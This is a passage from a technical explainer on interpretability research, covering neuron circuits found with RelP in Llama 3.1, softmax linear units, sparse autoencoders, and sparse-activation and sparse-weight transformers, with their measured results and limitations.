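If x doubles, a quadruples, so multiplying each input coordinate by its gradient and adding up the results gives 2a instead of a. For example, a neuron with matches of 3 and −2 has an activation of about −5.7, but this sum would be about −11.4. RelP halves the gradient so that the inputs' influences add up to the activation. Without this *half rule*, the score would double every time a path passed through a gated layer.

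RelP can be much more accurate than a plain gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with real interventions on 100 prompts that require a model to identify an indirect object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients. But Arora and colleagues found that RelP and a plain gradient method had the same average error, 0.08, on a Llama 3.1 benchmark of coarser circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers.

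Errors in the scores matter less here than in some other applications because Arora and colleagues tested the final circuits on the original model, without the fixed multipliers. Poor scores could lead them to choose a larger circuit than necessary, but couldn't make an unfaithful circuit look faithful.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 10,000 of the candidates, reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four templates. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, but RelP eliminated this difference. Almost none of the activations in Llama's SwiGLU layers are exactly zero, so a model can have small circuits without activation sparsity.

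The comparison gave the SAEs an advantage. A neuron circuit has no error term, but an SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error was between 1% and 15% of the variance. Arora and colleagues allowed an SAE's entire error vector at one position to join a circuit as a single unit, although this vector has thousands of coordinates and no description. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits in Pythia, performance fell severely. Removing the errors of the attention and feed-forward layers did less damage.

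The figure of 200 omits much of the mechanism, because the candidates were all feed-forward neurons and the attention layers kept running. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention has to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position of "cars", where the model predicts the verb.

There are also far more connections between neurons than there are neurons. When Arora and colleagues removed the weakest connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. A person couldn't read a diagram that large, but can trace the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in models trained with sparse weights.

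The results were similar in two models from another family, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates, and nearly as small as those made of SAE features. Using an SAE with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference to the size of the SAE circuits.

Ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits without the partner sentences, measuring each activation's difference from zero instead. Hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. However, the sentences still came from the templates, and m still compared the two verb forms. The experiment therefore shows that the search can work without pairs, but not that behaviour on ordinary text has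 equally small circuits.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see what the neurons in a circuit represent, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had previously traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

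For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. A language model had written separate descriptions of each neuron's positive and negative activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
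|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found, which is impressive given the different model and units. But the researchers who chose these 23 neurons out of 257 already knew the earlier result, and some of the descriptions fit their groups only loosely, such as that of a "Dallas" neuron that responds mainly to Houston.

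Arora and colleagues also manually excluded 12 neurons because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Excluding them makes the circuit easier to read but less complete. On a separate task of guessing a user's gender, at least three of the 12 had average scores above 9%, compared with the threshold of 0.5%.

Steering provides causal evidence for the groups. The researchers multiplied each group's activations separately by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes matched the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They chose one multiplier per group for the example, so a comparison with equally influential neurons from outside the groups would strengthen this evidence.

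A single neuron also had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its activation is negative. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the questions by scaling this activation between zero and twice its normal value. The model apparently relies on this neuron for the last step from a state to its capital.

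### Small circuits and polysemantic neurons

None of this shows that the neurons are monosemantic. The agreement templates contain only a narrow range of sentences, so a neuron that responds to plural nouns and to several unrelated things would look like a plural detector.

Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for the template about secretaries and cars. One neuron in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. Another, in layer 19, activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". A third has one description about production processes in the chemical industry and another about French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va". The last two neurons look polysemantic, but they are easier to describe when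 their positive and negative activations are treated separately.

The descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the answer, they found at least one neuron whose score depended strongly on that digit. One neuron in layer 21 scored higher on a random sum ending in 1 than on a random sum with a different last digit 99.9% of the time, but its description mentions only the word "and" before lists. The pattern is unlikely to be an accident of searching many neurons, because the same search found almost nothing for remainders after division by numbers other than 10 and its factors 2 and 5.

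This neuron may be monosemantic but badly described, or it may help with sums and also respond to lists. The circuit doesn't show which is true, because it includes only the neuron's effect on addition.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified one reason why neuron descriptions fail. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much each earlier token contributed to each neuron's strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a description based on the words near the active token can leave out much of what caused the activation.

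They therefore described groups of neurons by the input tokens that influence them and the output tokens that they promote. On the capitals task, descriptions written by language models predicted the influence of input tokens about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. For effects on the output, the language models' descriptions did better than the human labels, at 0.81 against 0.65. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also presents a method for automating this work. Automatic labels make circuits of hundreds of neurons more practical to study, but these correlations were measured on the capitals questions, and a neuron whose label is perfect there could still respond to something unrelated elsewhere.

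In a direct comparison by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The result doesn't establish that the features are more interpretable than hidden neurons specifically, because the comparison used the same broad definition of "neuron" that had made the circuits look so large.

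## Softmax linear units, an activation function designed for readable neurons

These neurons all come from models that nobody trained to be readable. In June 2022, three months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train readable models. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), they changed the activation function so that a few neurons would dominate on each token. They then judged how readable neurons from the new and ordinary models were, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

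### How the neurons compete

The ordinary models used GeLU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. GeLU multiplies each neuron's match by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that match. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, takes this number from a softmax over the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here x is the vector of matches, with one entry per neuron. Three small examples show the difference.

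| Matches | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.0, 0.84, 4.0, 0.84) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the second row, the large activations are about five times the small ones after GeLU and 80 times after SoLU. A large match reduces the weight of all the others, as in the older neural memories.

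The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0), concentrated in one neuron, and (2, 2, 2, 2), spread equally over four, have the same length. SoLU preserves 95% of the first vector's length but only 25% of the second's. A feature with its own neuron therefore has a larger effect than a feature spread over several, which favors aligning features with neurons during training.

Competition is much stronger in a layer of realistic width. If 4,095 other neurons all have a match of zero, a neuron with a match of 4 has an activation of only 0.05. Its match would have to be about 8.3 for its activation to be half as large as its match. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues split each layer into blocks, so neurons competed only within their own block.

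### The cost in performance

SoLU on its own made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater in larger models.

Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalisation directly after SoLU, hoping to correct the size of the activations and make training easier. This recovered the lost performance. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset.

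The researchers trained pairs of models, one ordinary and one using SoLU, with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same settings, which the researchers had not tuned for SoLU. With the normalisation, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size. Results on seven benchmarks were similar overall, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

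### What the raters found

The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, compared 60 random neurons from each SoLU model with 60 from its ordinary counterpart, using models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each neuron, a rater spent one to two minutes reading roughly 20 passages in which the neuron fired strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as a particular word or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

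In the four smaller models, about 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. With 240 neurons in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons per group, the margin of error on this difference is about ±17 percentage points, so the true gain could be zero or about as large as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the measured gain was smaller. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't work out in two minutes. Something about deep models could also weaken the effect of SoLU.

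Some of the gain may come from the extra normalisation rather than SoLU. The researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU, and rated 60 of its neurons. It scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

The biggest practical improvement was in the early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models. In SoLU models they found three early neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron fired on numbers only when they counted people. A last-layer neuron fired on "st" and promoted "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. Geva and colleagues had found patterns even in the lower layers of an ordinary model, but they used a much looser standard.

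In a one-layer model, a neuron's value affects the prediction without passing through later layers, so the researchers could check whether it agreed with the key. One neuron fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its value raised the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered those of common English words, as expected for a neuron that detects base64.

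### How normalisation can hide features

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that normalisation improved performance partly by bringing superposition back. The output of layer normalisation doesn't depend on the overall size of its input. If every entry becomes ten times smaller, so does the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by, and the result is the same. Layer normalisation can therefore make a vector large again after SoLU has made it small.

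A layer with four neurons and two features illustrates what this does to a neuron. Feature A uses only neuron 1, while feature B uses neurons 1 and 2 together. The last column omits the learned scale and offset.

| Features present | Matches | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
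| A and B | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

Neuron 1's activation is about ten times larger for A than for B after SoLU, but less than twice as large after normalisation. Feature B therefore has a substantial effect on the rest of the model when it occurs alone, but almost none when A is also present. Elhage and colleagues propose that real SoLU layers work the same way, with features that have their own neurons dominating when they are present, and features spread over several neurons having a large effect only on tokens where no such feature is present.

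The raters looked at activations before normalisation. For neuron 1, the highest activations would all come from texts about A, so the raters would call the neuron interpretable. They would miss B, even though later layers receive a strong signal from B.

The algebra makes the problem clearer. SoLU divides every entry by the same sum of exponentials, and normalisation cancels that division:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^x)$$

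The exponential still makes large matches dominate small ones on the same token, so SoLU does change what the model computes. The sum in the denominator has no effect on the model's predictions, but it does affect how a neuron's activation on one token compares with its activation on another. This comparison determines which texts are the neuron's top examples, so the raters' evidence depended partly on that sum.

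Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by collecting texts from the whole range of activations, before and after normalisation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more texts failed to fit the neuron's description after normalisation, especially when the activation was weak. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mostly in descriptions of body parts, and found the same pattern. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias.

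"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the recovery in performance with normalisation as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once features could share neurons again. This evidence is weak, because normalisation could also have helped for the reason it was originally added, which was to correct the very small activations that SoLU produces in wide layers.

They still judged SoLU favourably overall, because it let them understand many features they couldn't understand before. But they warned that the hidden features may be harder to study than those in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at SoLU's activations could wrongly believe they had found every feature.

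### Top examples as a target

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said they no longer consider their measure a good guide for designing monosemantic models. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations.

The examples that activate neurons most strongly may be a flawed but useful way to compare neurons within one model, but they can fail completely as a way to compare architectures, because a new activation function may simply move unrelated features from strong activations to weak ones. The share of neurons that look interpretable then rises, even though the neurons represent as many features as before. A fair comparison has to sample the whole range of activations. If a normalisation follows the activation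 function, the comparison should also use the normalised values, since the value matrix multiplies these.

Even strict raters can't correct for this if they see only the activations before normalisation. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore small activations and found a larger advantage for SoLU, about 60% against 20%. But SoLU had already shrunk the weak activations this rater saw, whether or not they still mattered after normalisation.

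The same concern applies to some later evidence. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's 2023 study in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons, also found that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. It scored explanations on a mix of random texts and the texts that activated each neuron most. For a neuron that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether the explanation can distinguish strong activations from zero. Other researchers used SoLU models as convenient test cases. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, tested an automated explanation method on a six-layer SoLU model because more of its neurons were thought to each represent a single feature.

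A commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online discussion of the SoLU paper, worried that researchers who keep whichever methods produce interpretable-looking models may end up selecting models whose real computation is hidden. If Elhage and colleagues are right about normalisation, ordinary training to predict text was enough to hide some of the SoLU models' features from the raters, even though nobody trained the models to fool them.

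### Why the group turned to sparse autoencoders

The Anthropic group kept looking for architectures without superposition, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This prevents superposition, because a feature can't be a combination of several active neurons. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual neurons were still polysemantic.

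They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each one determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

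If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. This polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it.

From this argument and their experiments, Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture can't produce a *fully* monosemantic language model. But the argument depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model could assign one each to A, B and C and recognise D when none of them fires, achieving zero loss. We therefore can't infer from the argument how many neurons would be monosemantic in a much wider sparse layer.

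The preference for the polysemantic neuron also depends on the loss function. With squared error, both arrangements in the one-neuron example have the same loss, 0.5. SAEs measure reconstruction with squared error, so they avoid this particular pressure towards polysemantic units. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, without changing the transformer itself.

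They also changed how they judged the results. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum, and a blinded annotator scored samples from across the range, covering 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score for the SAE features was 12, where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median for the neurons was 0, which means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

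SAE features were also less consistent when they were weakly active. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens when the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% when it was barely active. The annotator's other intervals showed the same tendency, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some polysemanticity may remain in the weak activations.

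### From small activations to exact zeros

SoLU makes most activations small but almost never exactly zero, so normalisation can enlarge them. Many later designs set small activations to zero, using either a top-K rule or a learned threshold. *LangFIR* (2026), which uses SAEs to find features specific to one language, describes SAEs that use each method.

In the four-neuron example, a threshold of 0.5 applied after SoLU would remove feature B's two activations of 0.37, but a top-2 rule would keep them when B occurs alone, because they are then the largest in the layer. Top-K limits how many neurons can represent a hidden feature on any one token, but it doesn't guarantee that a neuron's weak activations have the same meaning as its strong ones.

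*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses SoLU to argue for constraining the whole network, for example with sparse weights, because constraining one part may leave superposition possible elsewhere. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) still constrain activations, but they make the constraint exact by training a small language model with a top-K rule in every feed-forward layer.

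## A small transformer trained with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues call their model the Sparse Transformer. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 coordinates, and each feed-forward layer computes

$$FF(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(xW))\,V$$

Here K is the number of neurons that the rule keeps, so W holds the keys in its columns and V holds the values in its rows. In the main model each layer has 8,192 neurons and K is 8, so the average neuron fires on about one token in a thousand. The other activations are exactly zero, unlike in SoLU models, so the output of a layer is a sum of eight values, which a person can read one by one.

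Ye and colleagues applied their top-10 rule to finished models, whereas this model uses a top-eight rule throughout training. A neuron outside the top eight on a token gets no training signal from that token, so a neuron that never reaches the top eight never learns. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues therefore gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

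The models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, for about 4.9 billion tokens each. Each layer had M × 256 neurons, with M taking seven values from 1 to 64. Each width had four sparse models, with K = 8, 16, 32 and 64, and one dense model with no limit, for 35 models in total. All used the same random seed and saw the data in the same order.

### What sparsity costs in width

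The loss fell when layers had more neurons and when more neurons could be active. Korznikov and colleagues summarise this with a fitted law:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by about 2.6%, and doubling K lowers it by about 1%. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the law gives

$$1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969 \approx 1.44$$

The measured loss was 1.466, which differs from the law's prediction by 0.025. That error is more than half the 0.044 reduction in loss that the law predicts from raising K from 8 to 64 at this width. The law describes the overall trend well (R² = 0.944) but is much less reliable for estimating how much sparsity raises the loss of any one model.

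Under this law, the width M that keeps the loss constant is proportional to K^−0.4, so reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as many neurons. The ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents give a range of 1.9 to 3.0 times.

That figure compares two sparse models, and the penalty relative to a dense model is larger. A dense model with M = 4 had about the same loss as the sparse model with M = 32, so the model limited to eight active neurons had to be eight times as wide to roughly match the dense one.

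It also required more computation. To find the eight largest activations, the layer has to match the input against all 8,192 keys. Even if it computes with only eight values, it does about four times as many multiplications as the dense layer with 1,024 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about larger models because mixture-of-experts models routinely have 8 to 64 times the width without a proportional increase in computation. But those models skip whole blocks of neurons without matching the input against their keys, which the Sparse Transformer doesn't do.

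Dead neurons set another limit. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in a million. Doubling the width while keeping K at 8 raised the share to 22.9%, so it added only about 60% more live neurons. With M = 64 and K = 16, the share was 15.7%. Korznikov and colleagues chose M = 32 and K = 8 for their other experiments because that model was the sparsest with an acceptable share of dead neurons.

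### Readability at equal loss and at equal width

They then measured AutoInterp scores for 100 random neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from its strongest examples, then acted as the judge on 20 new texts per neuron. Chance level is 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
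| Dense, M = 4 (equal loss) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (equal width) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Having learned less doesn't explain the sparse model's higher score, because the dense model with M = 4 has the same loss and scores only 0.605. But that dense model has an eighth as many neurons, so the sparse model's advantage could come from its width. The dense model with M = 32 has as many neurons as the sparse model and scores 0.667, which is 0.199 lower. This remaining difference is therefore due to the top-K rule or to something that changed along with it.

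The dense model with M = 32 does have a lower loss than the sparse model, meaning it predicts text better. If better models were harder to describe, this would exaggerate the effect of sparsity. The smallest dense model is evidence against that, because it has the highest loss of the four models and also the lowest score.

The dense models' scores rise with width, as expected if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) also found that adding neurons to each layer of a toy model made its neurons more monosemantic. The rise is modest, and the intervals for M = 4 and M = 32 overlap. The Pythia comparison showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, but this test is cleaner because only the width changes. Multiplying the width by 32 added 0.102 to the score, while applying the top-K rule at a fixed width added about twice as much.

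### How far to trust the score

A text counts as active for a sparse neuron only if the neuron is among the top eight in its layer, but for a dense neuron it counts whenever the activation is above zero. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, so the test is harder for dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test the dense model with a top-8 rule added after training, which would have been a useful control. Ye and colleagues gained about 0.06 on Gemma and Llama from their top-10 rule, and a similar effect here would explain less than a third of the difference between the two models.

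There is also no score for an untrained Sparse Transformer. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues used the same judge model to test SAE features with random keys, and most scored no higher than 0.7. Random keys in a Sparse Transformer probably wouldn't average near 0.866.

The intervals in the table reflect variation from the choice of 100 neurons, but not from retraining the models with another seed or using another judge. Either change could affect the size of the difference between the sparse and dense models, but the difference is large enough that neither is likely to reverse it.

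A more serious gap is that Korznikov and colleagues scored only one of their 28 top-K models. We don't know whether K = 64 would give most of the benefit with much less extra width, or whether the neurons become readable only near K = 8. The team has released all 35 models, so someone else could test this.

They also looked at 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. They knew the neurons came from the sparse model and didn't do the same check on a dense one. But they published texts from the middle and bottom of each neuron's activation range as well as the top, so readers can check whether a description still fits when the neuron is weakly active.

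Some neurons are interpretable. A neuron in the third layer fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson". At a tenth of its peak activation, it still fires on "lesson" or on "that" after "learned". Its value promotes "that" and "day", which makes sense because stories often continue with "that day". A neuron in the last layer fires on "sure" in "made sure" and promotes "to".

A neuron in the fourth layer fires in less consistent contexts. It is active on 0.45% of tokens, over four times the average. It fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires at half strength on the comma after "Earlier that day", and at a tenth of its peak on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". So even with a limit of eight active neurons per layer, a neuron's weak activations can still fail to match the description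 that fits its strongest ones, as in SAEs.

The training text makes all of this easier. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and stock endings, and some of the neurons respond to these, such as "From that day on". The dense models were trained on the same stories and still scored poorly, so simple text alone doesn't make neurons readable. But a model may need simple text to work with only eight active neurons per layer and to have as many neurons as concepts. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this size can't handle abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

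### Circuits for single predictions

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction on its own. They ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero, and expressed faithfulness (F) and completeness (C) as shares of the full model's probability, without subtracting a baseline.

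Eleven neurons reached F = 0.95, and ablating them reduced the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its original value (C = 0.20). Early neurons in this circuit respond to "for", "something" and "to", and others represent hunger or a named character. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and finally "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. The direction of the effect fits the neuron's description, but a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal use, so little can be inferred about the neuron's ordinary role from the size of the effect.

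Fifteen more prompts gave similar circuits. Of all 16 prompts, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. Completeness was less consistent:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | C at that size | C with 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.198 | 0.142 |
| oven | 14 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.606 | 0.379 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 | 0.625 |

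Three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". But "mirror" keeps about 90% of its probability when those three are removed, and over 60% when the best 20 neurons are removed. Other neurons can evidently make the same prediction, so the three-neuron circuit correctly describes one of several ways the model can make it.

Few of the model's 40,960 neurons are candidates for the 12-neuron circuit. If each of the ten words about Jack is one token, at most 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 activations are non-zero across the prompt, and the rest cannot affect the output. This small candidate set is an advantage of top-K layers, since Arora and colleagues had to search about 2.3 million candidates for a five-word sentence in Llama. But it also weakens one of the controls, in which ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged.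 Eleven neurons drawn from the whole model would include, on average, about 0.1 that fire on this prompt, so drawing them from the active neurons would be a better test.

### Known neurons as a test for SAEs and transcoders

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. In a top-K layer, the SAE's features can be checked against known values, because the layer's output is a sum of eight values from a fixed list. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer of the main model, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true value they found the most similar learned value, then averaged the cosine similarities.

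The transcoder's average similarity was 0.709 and the SAE's was 0.465. The best match among 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so the SAE is closer to chance than to full recovery. The transcoder also recovered keys, with a similarity of 0.564. Its relative squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

The SAE's result is surprising because the layer meets the SAE's assumptions exactly. An SAE whose decoder contained the 8,192 true values could in principle write every output as a sum of eight of them. The SAE also has the easier task, because its input is the same output it has to reconstruct. But the transcoder has nearly the same form as the layer, so it could have an advantage by copying it. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features and tried two other sparsity rules, with three seeds for each version. The transcoder did better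 every time. With four active features, for example, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

So a transcoder is the better choice for finding the parts that a feed-forward layer computes with, at least in a layer like this one. But it didn't find all of them, even though it could have copied the layer almost exactly. If two neurons usually fire together, either method can merge them into one feature with little added error. The merged feature differs from the model's neurons but may be perfectly readable, so low similarity doesn't show that a person can't describe a feature.

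### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used this layer to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, to reproduce the sparse layer's outputs. Its relative squared error was 0.078. To see how the dense layer represented each sparse neuron, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which that sparse neuron fired.

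About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this average activity for a typical sparse neuron. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. The second number mostly follows from the first, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 connections each, spread across 1,024 dense neurons, average 160 connections per dense neuron. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

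Activity alone could be misleading because seven other sparse neurons usually fire on the same token. The weights provide a second check. Korznikov and colleagues predicted each dense neuron's key and value by averaging those of its sparse neurons, weighting each sparse neuron by its share of the dense neuron's activity. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the real vectors, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Sparse neurons that often fired together also tended to share dense neurons.

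This is what we would expect if dense neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them. But a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason, because the dense model with M = 32 has as many neurons as the sparse one and was trained on the same stories, yet its neurons scored only 0.667. Having enough neurons apparently isn't sufficient when nothing limits how many a model can use at once.

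### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

A Sparse Transformer's neurons are rarely active, but their connections are dense, with 67 million possible connections between the neurons of two successive layers. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have the opposite design, with very few connections but a quarter of activations non-zero. Their *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the aim as many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

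Most of these models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates. Training starts with dense weights and gradually removes more of them over the first half of the run. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues give each component an on-off switch and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few components as possible. A component can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. Switched-off components stay at their average activation.

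The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could list everything they might affect. The component count isn't comparable with the median of 12 neurons in the Sparse Transformer. Gao and colleagues count reads, writes and attention channels, and their circuit has to work on every example of the task. Korznikov and colleagues count only feed-forward neurons, leave the attention layers running, and fit each circuit to one prompt.

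Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. A correct prediction about an unfamiliar input is stronger evidence than a good faithfulness score. However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in this detail. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

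Sparse weights require far more computation than top-K activations. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, but scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside but accepts it because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

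Both designs trade off width against sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of non-zero weights, wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. Sparser activations also helped, but only up to a point, after which the balance between loss and circuit size got worse. Their models usually keep a quarter of activations, while the Sparse Transformer keeps 0.1%. One study measured circuits in weight-sparse models and the other measured descriptions of neurons, so the results don't contradict each other. But they are a reason not to assume that the smallest K is best for every purpose.

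### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

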